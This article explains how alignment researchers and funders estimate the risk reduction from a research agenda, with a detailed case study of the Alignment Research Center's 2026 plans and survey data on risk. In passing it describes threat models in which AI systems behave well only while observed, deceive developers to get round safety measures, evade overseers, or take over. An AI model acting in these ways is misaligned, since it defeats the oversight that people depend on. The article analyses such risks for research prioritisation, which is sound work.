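# Estimating how much an AI alignment research agenda reduces catastrophic risk

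## The basic calculation and where it came from

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist today, pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of the people who do or fund this work believe that a powerful system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and they want to use their time and money where they will reduce that risk the most. They therefore have to choose between research agendas, which are sustained lines of research with a shared goal and method. For example, one group looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which describe how the arithmetic inside a model produces its behaviour, while another builds monitors to catch a misbehaving model before it does damage.

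Funders can't choose between alignment agendas by watching results. A charity that hands out malaria nets can compare districts with and without them. An alignment funder has to decide before a catastrophe that can happen only once, and if it never happens, nobody will know for certain which agenda, if any, prevented it. Funders noticed this difficulty early. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, recommended $119,670. Its question was which projects would most reduce the risk from superintelligent AI, given that such systems were probably many years off and would probably have different architectures from those in use at the time.

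Some researchers and funders estimate how large the risk is, then multiply it by a series of fractions to get the part that a particular agenda would remove.

### The formula

The estimate starts from the baseline risk, which is the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody pursues the agenda but other safety work continues. This probability means little unless the estimator specifies the catastrophe and the date by which it would happen. A 20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is a different claim from a 20% chance that AI systems escape human control by 2035.

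Most agendas address only part of the baseline risk because they help with some threat models more than others. A threat model is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In one, a model learns during training to seek reward, then evades its overseers because they would otherwise stop it. In another, terrorists use an obedient model to design a pathogen. Better tools for interpreting a model's internals might help a lot with the first threat but very little with the second.

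The full calculation is:

reduction = R × s × p × a × e × c

R is the baseline risk. The share addressed, s, is the fraction of R that comes from the threat models the agenda works on. The success probability, p, is the chance that the agenda reaches a stated research goal in time to matter. Adoption, a, is the chance that the developers who create the risk use a successful result, or the degree to which they use it. The effect, e, is the fraction of the addressed risk that disappears if the research succeeds and developers use the result. The counterfactual factor, c, is the fraction of the benefit that would not have arrived in time without this work. If another team would have found the same thing a month later, c is close to zero.

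Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Take an agenda that tries to detect deceptive models by reading their internals. Its researchers may give themselves a 10% chance of success overall. But p is the chance of success in worlds where models really do deceive, and those may also be the worlds where their internals are hardest to read. If that chance is 5%, the final answer halves. The same applies to adoption. A developer that ignores most safety papers might still use a method that works and requires few resources, so its general record is a poor guide to a.

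Both p and e also depend on the stated goal. A modest goal, such as flagging some deceptive answers, has a high p and a low e, whereas a complete account of why a model behaves as it does has a low p and a high e. An estimate that combines p from the modest goal with e from the ambitious one doesn't correspond to any agenda.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They are for an agenda that addresses half the risk and has a one-in-ten chance of reaching its goal. If it reached that goal, its adoption and effect would both be moderate.

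| Factor | Value | Risk remaining in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, R | 20% | 20 percentage points |
| Share of risk addressed, s | 0.5 | 10 |
| Success probability, p | 0.1 | 1 |
| Adoption, a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect, e | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Counterfactual factor, c | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The agenda lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%. The product is only 0.001, even though no input except p is especially pessimistic.

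Figures this small are awkward to write as percentages, so some estimators use the microdoom, a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* applies the unit to the work of additional researchers and illustrates its size in lives and dollars. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom corresponds to saving about 8,000 lives. The top charities of the evaluator GiveWell save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 8,000 lives at that rate would cost $40 million. The invented agenda's tenth of a percentage point is 1,000 microdooms, which corresponds to 8 million lives, or $40 billion.

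Those conversions hold only if the catastrophe kills everyone. If R stands for the chance that AI systems seize control, and some takeovers would leave most people alive, the figure of 8,000 lives is too high. The figure is also an expected value, so in about 999 cases out of 1,000 the invented agenda does not change whether the catastrophe happens.

People often state the same result as a relative reduction, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points from a baseline of 20% becomes a reduction of 0.5%. Both the absolute and the relative figure are written as "percent", which makes them easy to confuse. Someone who reads the relative 0.5% as absolute will think the risk falls from 20% to 19.5%, which is 5,000 microdooms, five times the true answer. Someone who reads the absolute 0.1% as relative will calculate a fall of only 0.02 percentage points, or 200 microdooms, a fifth of the true answer. Either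 mistake puts the answer off by a factor of 1/R, so the error grows as the baseline shrinks and reaches a factor of 50 at a baseline of 2%.

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), the executive director of the Alignment Research Center put the effect of the centre's next few years of work at "a couple percent". Only the example that follows, a fall from 20% to 19.6%, makes clear that the figure is relative, which means a reduction of 4,000 microdooms. A reader who stopped before the example could have taken the figure to mean two percentage points, or 20,000 microdooms.

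The relative reduction is s × p × a × e × c, so it doesn't depend on the baseline risk, R. For the invented agenda, a funder who thinks the baseline is 2% gets an absolute reduction of 100 microdooms and a funder who thinks it is 20% gets 1,000, but both get a relative reduction of 0.5%. If they agree on the other five factors, they will rank two alignment agendas in the same order. To compare alignment with other work, such as preventing pandemics, they need the absolute reduction, and then their disagreement about R matters a great deal.

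### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The habit of multiplying factors like these comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Around 2013, while working on GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky began judging problems by three criteria. Importance is how much is at stake, tractability is how readily extra effort makes progress, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives.

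In that form the criteria were a checklist. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, turned them into an equation for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which acknowledges the debt in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. The units are what make it work:

- importance = good done per percent of the problem solved
- tractability = percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources
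- neglectedness = percent increase in resources per extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and gives the good done per extra dollar. For example, if solving a problem completely would remove ten percentage points of risk, each percent solved would remove 1,000 microdooms. If the field spends $100 million, and 1% more resources would solve another 0.1% of the problem, then an extra $1 million would reduce risk by 100 microdooms.

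The three-factor equation resembles R × s × p × a × e × c. Importance corresponds to R and s, and tractability combines p, a and e. But their results aren't interchangeable, because the three-factor equation gives the value of the next dollar, while the six-factor formula gives the value of an entire agenda.

Research needed further theory because nobody knows beforehand how hard a research problem is. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014), Cotton-Barratt asked how much a society should spend on projects in medicine and nuclear fusion when it cannot foresee their results. He answered in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) with a formula that defined tractability mathematically. It rests on the idea that ignorance about difficulty usually spans orders of magnitude. Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years,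 with each tenfold band equally likely. There are three bands, so each tenfold increase in total effort adds a one-in-three chance of success, and each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single extra year adds ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

### The first calculators

Cotton-Barratt did much of this work at the Global Priorities Project, which in 2014 was still new and planned to try out several kinds of project (Grace 2014, *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*). He applied the method to AI in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), where he compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at its arriving in the following five decades. He valued each kind of work by multiplying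 the probability of facing the problem by the probability that a marginal unit of work would solve it.

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs. By their median estimates, the early scenario was only 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would eventually receive ten times the resources. The product, 3.3, favours work on the early scenario. A second model, which assumed that work done now attracts more work in future, gave 0.66 and favoured the later scenario. Individual estimates varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the resource ratio alone, and Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. He was hesitant to take the outputs at face value, but he did conclude that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude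 better than the other.

This led to an interactive calculator, which he and a collaborator put on the Global Priorities Project's website. It estimated the chance that one person would avert an existential catastrophe by joining the AI safety research community. The user supplied three numbers: the total existential risk from highly capable AI, given the safety work people would do anyway; the size of the research community by the time such systems arrived; and the percentage of bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert.

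With a risk of 20%, a community of 1,000 and 10% of bad scenarios averted per doubling, the logarithmic rule makes one extra person about 0.14% of a doubling. The career is then worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.00144, or about 29 microdooms. The calculator's makers suggested a benchmark of one in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they seem to have a large influence over the future, so a career with a much smaller chance than that of averting catastrophe is probably a poor use of one person's share of that influence. Twenty-nine microdooms is almost 300,000 times the benchmark. A benchmark that low may help someone decide whether to enter the field, but it doesn't help them choose what to work on there.

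The makers expected answers within a few orders of magnitude of the truth. They granted that the calculator left out how early research can steer a field and how some problems have to be solved one step at a time. One early user objected that it had replaced one baffling question with two, namely how large the risk is and how much of it a doubling would avert. The reply was that people have better intuitions about these two questions than about the original. That defence is reasonable, but it gives no way to check whether the intuitions are any good.

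### Why single agendas came later

The calculator's doubling question covers s, p, a, e and c from the six-factor formula in a single estimate. Estimating for a field or a career is attractive because the user need not know what the researchers are trying to do, whether it will work or who would use it.

There was also a principled argument for starting with whole fields. *Factoring cost-effectiveness*, also from the Global Priorities Project, splits the value of an intervention into the cost-effectiveness of its area and a "leverage ratio", which is how much better or worse the intervention is than the area as a whole. People have little everyday experience of comparing areas and get little feedback when they do, so explicit models are useful there. Leverage depends on things like the quality of the team and how sensible its plan is, which experienced people can judge much as investors judge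 companies. Choosing the area first also saves work, because the evaluator can then ignore interventions outside it.

The argument doesn't apply well to alignment agendas. Whether neural networks have explanations that people can find is as remote from everyday experience as any comparison between causes, and the feedback is no better. If those are the reasons to model areas explicitly, they apply to agendas too. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* goes further and argues that there is often no distinction between evaluating causes and evaluating interventions.

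Even for causes, very few people try to solve the framework's formal equation, according to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*. Open Philanthropy uses the three criteria as proxies where a direct estimate of cost-effectiveness is "too difficult or error-prone" (Oehlsen 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*).

People who do complete the calculation have often been deciding what to do with their own lives. The calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* began as one person's attempt to choose between working on AI safety and founding a company to give away the proceeds. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* compares the probability of doom with and without the user's contribution. Its inputs include when the user believes advanced AI and a solution to alignment will arrive, the role of the user's organisation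 in alignment, and how much the user helps that organisation. The organisation's choice of research affects the result only through the number for its role.

The inputs are also easier to find for a field than for a single agenda. For R, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected estimates from 89 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 80 experts. Their estimates vary widely, but no tournament provides any for whether one laboratory's theory of neural networks will succeed by 2028. The people who know most about that are usually those whose careers depend on the theory.

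## A complete estimate for one agenda: the Alignment Research Center in 2026

In August 2026 Paul Christiano went back to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly mathematical research on alignment. He had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In *Returning to ARC* he explained, with numerical estimates, why he had passed up other jobs for this one. The post gives the fullest published estimate for a single alignment agenda, and readers can reconstruct most of the calculation. It is also a recruitment notice, and Christiano admits to a "biased view" of the agenda's promise.

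### What ARC is trying to do

Developers mostly check a model by running it on many inputs and examining the outputs, which works badly for rare failures. A model that does something catastrophic once in ten million inputs will pass a million random tests about 90% of the time. Testing works even worse if the model can recognise tests and behave well only during them. Training has the same weakness, because it rewards and penalises behaviour only on the training inputs. A model with the goals its developers intended gets the same training signal as one that behaves identically in training and differently afterwards.

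ARC hopes to get around this by analysing the network's internal computations. Its researchers would find a mechanistic explanation of why a model behaves as it does in training, use it to predict what the model will do in situations that training didn't cover, and then train the model to avoid any bad behaviour they predict. Suppose a model answers honestly only when it believes it is being trained. A good explanation would include that condition, so developers could predict the later dishonesty and penalise it without having seen an example.

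*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler scheme. A group of AI systems, the "catastrophe detector", labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. A search looks for inputs that trigger the detector, while training makes the model trigger it less often. This training removes only the failures that the search finds. ARC wants to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, even if no sample has contained one, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

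*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Alignment Research Center researcher Michael Winer, illustrates a "mechanistic" estimate with an example about whole numbers. Every number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. One method is to score 1,000 randomly chosen numbers and assume the rest have the same average. If 520 of them get +1 and 480 get −1, the estimate is 0.04. The mechanistic method starts from the argument that the two scores should be equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. This gives an estimate of zero before anyone has checked any numbers. Scoring the same 1,000 numbers then shifts the estimate only by their own contribution, which is 40 divided by a billion.

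The rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. This matters because a model may be behaving well on purpose while observed, but under this rule a wrong starting argument can give a terrible estimate. ARC responds that whenever such an argument fails, there is a better one that would repair it.

### The two bets

Christiano thinks the plan rests on two bets, and that answer is the first: every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. His example is simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table instead of spreading out evenly, as one would expect. Somebody has eventually worked out the reason for essentially every surprising result like this. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a version of the idea the "no coincidence principle". Nobody can yet explain a large neural network in this way. Christiano can observe that GPT-5.6 solves a certain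 kind of maths problem at a high rate, but he can't derive the rate from the model's workings. He still thinks an explanation very likely exists.

Christiano calls the other bet much riskier. It is that explaining a phenomenon is not too much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network by many small adjustments, finds far more complicated behaviour, and ARC hopes that it can find the explanations too. Christiano puts this at "less than 50-50".

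Cryptography gives one reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible study of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, an explanation could exist but be infeasible to find by studying them. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. So developers would have to run ARC's tools throughout training and couldn't just hand over a finished model for inspection.

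Christiano defines ARC's "most ambitious goals" in three parts:

- ARC can find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work on models trained on real-world data, where what a model has learned about the world has to be separated from the machinery it computes with.
- The explanations give estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't, but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

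By mid-2026 ARC was some way from all three. It had an algorithm for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network that was more efficient than sampling, but only on average across networks with random weights. Training adds structure to the weights, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem with such structure and has spent very little time on real-world data. Christiano told a commenter that explaining the networks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny test models, "would be a huge milestone". One of the harder ones has 432 parameters, compared with trillions in the largest language models.

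### Recovering the missing factors

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance (p) of reaching the ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. This is lower than the chance that both bets are right, because ARC also has to build the tools in time. If there were a 90% chance that explanations exist, and a 40% chance that they are feasible to compute if they do, both bets would be right 36% of the time. A 10% chance of success would then mean that ARC finishes in time in just over a quarter of those cases.

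The other stated result is the fall in takeover risk. A fall from 20% to 19.6%, for example, is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% in relative terms.

Between the 10% and the 2% Christiano offers only words. Success would cut takeover risk "by a lot", which covers s, a and e, and doing the work now "significantly increases the probability of success", which is close to c. But the formula fixes their product:

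0.02 = 0.1 × (s × a × e × c), so s × a × e × c = 0.2

Many sets of beliefs give 0.2. The values in this table are invented, and every row fits the published numbers.

| s | a | e | c | Share of all takeover risk that success removes (s × a × e) | What a person with these values believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 40% | Success would help a lot, and half the benefit would have come anyway |
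| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 80% | Success nearly solves the problem, but most of the benefit would have come anyway |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% | Only ARC can do this, and most of the risk remains afterwards |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 25% | ARC would have a complete solution that few developers use |

These people agree on the value of ARC but should disagree about what to do next. Someone who expects few developers to use the solution should spend money on persuading them, since doubling adoption would double the benefit. Someone who expects every developer to use it would be wasting that money, and should worry mainly that others (perhaps future AI systems) will do the same research anyway. Christiano's wording is some evidence against the row in which success removes only 20% of the risk, since 20% is hardly "a lot", but it doesn't settle much else.

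The 0.2 is also less certain than it looks. Christiano's total includes "other smaller paths to impact", which don't depend on the ambitious goals. If those account for a quarter of the 0.4 points, the main route contributes 0.3 points and the product of the four factors is 0.15. A "couple percent" could be 1.5% to 2.5%, and "~10%" could be 8% or 12%. Even ignoring the smaller paths, this rounding could put the product anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.31.

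### Breakdown and takeover

Christiano also puts a 20–30% chance on existing methods for alignment and control breaking down before broadly superhuman AI. This isn't a direct estimate of R, though it looks like one. In a footnote he says that it is similar to his overall probability of AI takeover, and that the similarity is "a bit coincidental".

Methods "break down", in Christiano's sense, when developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. An AI could still take over before then if developers apply sound methods badly. Even after a breakdown, takeover might be avoided because researchers find new methods in time or people agree not to build systems they can't control. One reader thought a total of only 20–30% was inconsistent with takeover being fairly likely even when existing methods could have worked. Christiano replied that some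 breakdowns don't end in takeover.

The arithmetic works. If the chance of breakdown is 25% and half of breakdowns end in takeover, breakdowns contribute 12.5 percentage points of risk. For the total to be 20%, the other 7.5 points must come from the 75% of cases in which the methods hold, so the chance of takeover in those cases is 10%. If "fairly likely" means much more than 10%, either the total must be higher or fewer breakdowns must end in takeover.

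This split gives a rough idea of s. Christiano calls ARC the most promising single "backup plan" if existing methods fail. If ARC's work helped only when those methods failed, it would address 12.5 of the 20 points, and s would be 0.625. The other three factors would then have to multiply to 0.32. s would be larger if ARC's tools also helped developers who had applied sound methods badly. That seems plausible, since an estimate of how often a model will fail could show them that their training hadn't worked.

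### How soon failure would show

ARC is pursuing a specific technical bet that evidence can refute, so Christiano thinks that if it fails, there is "a significant probability" that ARC's researchers will realise this within 6–12 months (between February and August 2027).

Recognising failure early would reduce the time ARC spends on the agenda without changing the 2%. Suppose ARC plans four years of work with a 10% chance of success, and half of the failures would become clear after one year. ARC then stops after a year 45% of the time and works all four years 55% of the time, for an average of 2.65 years. The expected reduction per year of work goes up by about half, provided that the researchers do stop and have something useful to move on to. Other groups would also learn from the result. Christiano thinks that the most ambitious interpretability research, which also looks for explanations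 strong enough to train against, should be analysed in the same way as ARC's agenda, so evidence that finding explanations takes too many resources would count against both.

The Alignment Research Center's Winer writes that continued failure to find good toy examples of structure in trained networks "will be a huge red flag", and a year may be long enough to see such a failure. But he expects it to be years before ARC can test its techniques for another part of the plan, which is deciding what behaviour a model should be trained towards. Good results after a year would therefore raise p, but they wouldn't come close to showing that the whole plan works.

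### Replies that dispute the numbers

The sharpest dispute in the comments on the post is over the 20–30% figure. One commenter argues that no deployed alignment technique has a chance of scaling further. The commenter says most so-called alignment work is building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at about the same rate across developers' models, regardless of how much each developer had invested in alignment. Christiano replied that he counts adjustments to training environments as existing techniques and thinks they are more likely to help than the commenter does.

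This criticism raises the estimated value of ARC's work. If the chance of breakdown is 80% instead of 25% and everything else in the split above stays the same, breakdowns contribute 40 points of takeover risk instead of 12.5, and ARC's work removes about 1.3 points instead of 0.4. Pessimism about everyone else's methods is a reason to fund a backup, though the commenter might also think that ARC will fail.

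Christiano thinks developers aren't pushing existing methods close to their limits, and that pushing them harder could significantly reduce the risk. This is a better argument against ARC, and he himself called it one of the main arguments against working on a project like it. If most takeovers would happen because developers applied sound methods badly, s is small for a backup plan, and a good engineer may do more by improving the training and monitoring that developers already use.

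Other commenters disputed e. One argued that alignment isn't a property of a network at all, because whether an action serves someone depends on what they meant, what they had permitted and who else it affects, and no description of the model's computation, however detailed, contains those facts. When another commenter asked how ARC's methods would preserve the intended meaning of a safety property, Christiano answered that ARC is starting with phenomena that have precise definitions and will then move to things people can observe. Elsewhere under the post he suggested that a developer could ask for the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong on investigation, which should jump when a model starts trying to take over. He concedes that this fails if an investigation would miss the takeover, and that his ideas for pointing at facts nobody can observe are "far from a complete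 story". The objection seems too strong as a reason to dismiss the method, because a reliable warning of that sort would prevent many catastrophes without any definition of human intent. But it seems right about the method's limits, and an e of 1, as in the table's last row, is hard to defend.

Another commenter was "pretty confident" that the plan would fail, comparing it to a bet that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false). Christiano denied the connection but agreed that the plan might well fail. The two may not disagree much about the odds, since Christiano puts the chance that ARC misses its ambitious goals at 90%.

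### The higher risk figures of November 2026

Three months after the post, Christiano gave much more alarming estimates of R at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, though not necessarily everyone.

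A week later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. He had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he was speaking as a private citizen.

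These figures have already become less precise as people repeat them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, restates the coin flip as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if developers press ahead, which drops the three-year limit and covers a broader range of outcomes. Christiano wasn't attached to one number. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as saying on the second night of the lectures that the risk needs preparation whether people put it at 50%, 5% or 90%.

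The 50% figure and the August baseline don't measure quite the same thing, because the August baseline has no date and doesn't assume that developers go as fast as they can. If the other factors stayed the same, putting 50% into the August estimate would make the 2% relative reduction equal to a full percentage point, two and a half times the original 0.4. But Christiano sounded more worried in November partly because superintelligence might come very soon, which would leave ARC less time and so lower p. If p fell from 10% to 4%, the whole gain from the higher baseline would disappear.

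It could disappear even if p stayed at 10% in the futures where ARC has time to work. Suppose the 50% is made up of 30 points from futures in which superintelligence arrives within a year and 20 points from slower ones. If ARC can't finish within a year, it can't reduce the 30 points. Its 2% applies only to the other 20, so the reduction is again 0.4 percentage points.

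## How much of the risk an agenda addresses

An agenda can remove at most R × s of risk, where R is the baseline risk and s is the share of it that comes from the threat models the agenda works on. If R is 20% and s is a quarter, complete success with full adoption removes at most five percentage points. There are many estimates of R, ranging from about 0.1% to 50%, but few of s. The best-known dispute about a value of s, over research on AI systems that deliberately deceive their developers, involved almost no numbers.

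### What the surveys of baseline risk asked

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered that version of the question. In 2026 a different team put the same wording to 241 language models and published the replies in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

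Other surveys used different questions. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts from industry, academia and policy to make regular forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In 2023 the same institute had brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI, thinking that discussion might settle some of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their estimates.

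| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Language models, 2026 | Same wording | 10% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% |
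| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Same event | Median 10% |
| "Concerned" group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| "Skeptical" group, 2023 | Same event | 0.12% |

Estimates of R vary partly because people define the catastrophe differently. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with a colleague's guess that about a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction. So his R is about 35% if the catastrophe is takeover and about 9% if it is extinction.

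The choice of respondents matters at least as much. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience almost the same question as the 2023 survey, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and most of the summit attendees had built careers on it. A broad survey of AI researchers has the opposite weakness. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. The language models' answers don't help much because the models were trained on much the same text, and the researchers who questioned them warn against treating the replies as independent judgements.

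When respondents have no firm view, a question's wording can affect their answers more than anything else. In one test on the general public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage and offered different example probabilities. Specialists probably have steadier views, but they still disagree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible and others consider it likely.

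A funder also has to choose between the median and the mean of the 1,321 researchers' estimates of R. The absolute reduction scales with R, so someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 16.2%. This makes the estimated reduction from every agenda three times as large as it would be with the median. But a few careless answers of 90% would raise the mean and hardly change the median.

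As with ARC, an agenda can reduce only the part of R that comes after it finishes. The expert panel's median estimate of the risk if AI progresses rapidly is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. On those figures, most of the century's risk comes after 2030, so an agenda that finishes in 2032 can still address much of it.

These respondents all forecast what will happen if current research continues, whereas R leaves out the agenda being evaluated. For a single agenda such as ARC's, this changes the estimate by a fraction of a percentage point. For alignment research as a whole, the difference could be large, and subtracting the field's benefit from a forecast that already includes it would count that benefit twice.

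### Dividing the risk among threat models

In August 2020, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations answered a survey about shares. They supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of five scenarios:

- A single system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally makes many AI systems seek influence, and they eventually fail catastrophically.
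- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI contribute to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The medians for these scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. Individual respondents divided the risk much less evenly than these medians suggest. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. For the hostile single system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, which is a fourfold difference in s for an agenda that addresses only that scenario. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

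Medians also can't simply be added. The top three scenarios in the list involve misaligned AI, and their medians add up to no more than 37.5%, but when the survey team added up each person's three answers, the median total was 50%. For an agenda that helped with all three, s should be 0.5, at least for that group of researchers in 2020.

Dividing one survey's answer by another's gives worse results. The same 75 researchers gave a median estimate of 10% for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Soon afterwards, another survey asked 44 researchers only about cases where AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%. Dividing the second figure by the first would attribute 300% of the risk to misaligned AI. The two groups came from different mixes of organisations and saw different questions, so one group's answer shouldn't be divided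 by the other's.

Newer surveys cover more threats but provide less information about each threat's share of the total risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated risks within their own expertise and could revise their answers after seeing others' ratings and reasons. Assuming organisations add no new protections, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, and AI misalignment about 17%.

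The survey's 17% for misalignment does not translate directly into a share of R, because the survey defines "catastrophe" to include any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, as well as serious damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A lower threshold also includes different threats. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. An agenda that made AI more reliable in power grids could have a large s for disasters of that size and an s close to zero for human extinction.

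Almost all of the 241 language models rated loss of control the most likely of four causes of existential risk, but their answers don't show what fraction of the risk it accounts for. The summit attendees wanted more resources for work on people using AI to seize power, and slightly fewer for misaligned takeover. But the question was about extra resources, so some may have thought the larger threat already had enough. Field notes the lack of data on which scenarios experts find plausible. The 2020 survey is still the closest thing to a direct estimate of s.

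### Wentworth, Shlegeris and the slice that scheming takes

An AI system is scheming when it intentionally deceives its developers to get around their safety measures. Control research tries to prevent such a system from causing unacceptable harm even if it isn't aligned. In January 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that this work mostly doesn't affect existential risk. He thinks it addresses only scheming by early transformative AI, systems of roughly human ability that can greatly accelerate research, while the danger lies mainly in the superintelligence that comes next.

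The typical disaster in Wentworth's account doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone. A developer asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI returns what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, and the developer's researchers don't understand the problem well enough to spot the mistake. They go ahead and build it, and discover too late that they hadn't solved alignment. In one variant, somebody checks whether the early AI is scheming and correctly concludes that it isn't, but its answer is still wrong.

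Wentworth suspects that many researchers arrive at a total risk of 2–20% by estimating how likely early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for early scheming but thinks it leaves out most of the risk. Suppose two researchers both put the risk from early scheming at 10%. The first counts no other risk, so the total risk R is 10% and the share s that comes from early scheming is 1. The second also expects superintelligence to be nearly always fatal, and might have R = 99% and s = 0.1. R × s is about 10 percentage points for both, so a smaller share of a larger total doesn't by itself make control research less valuable. The argument also needs the premise that people who survive early AI will probably die anyway.

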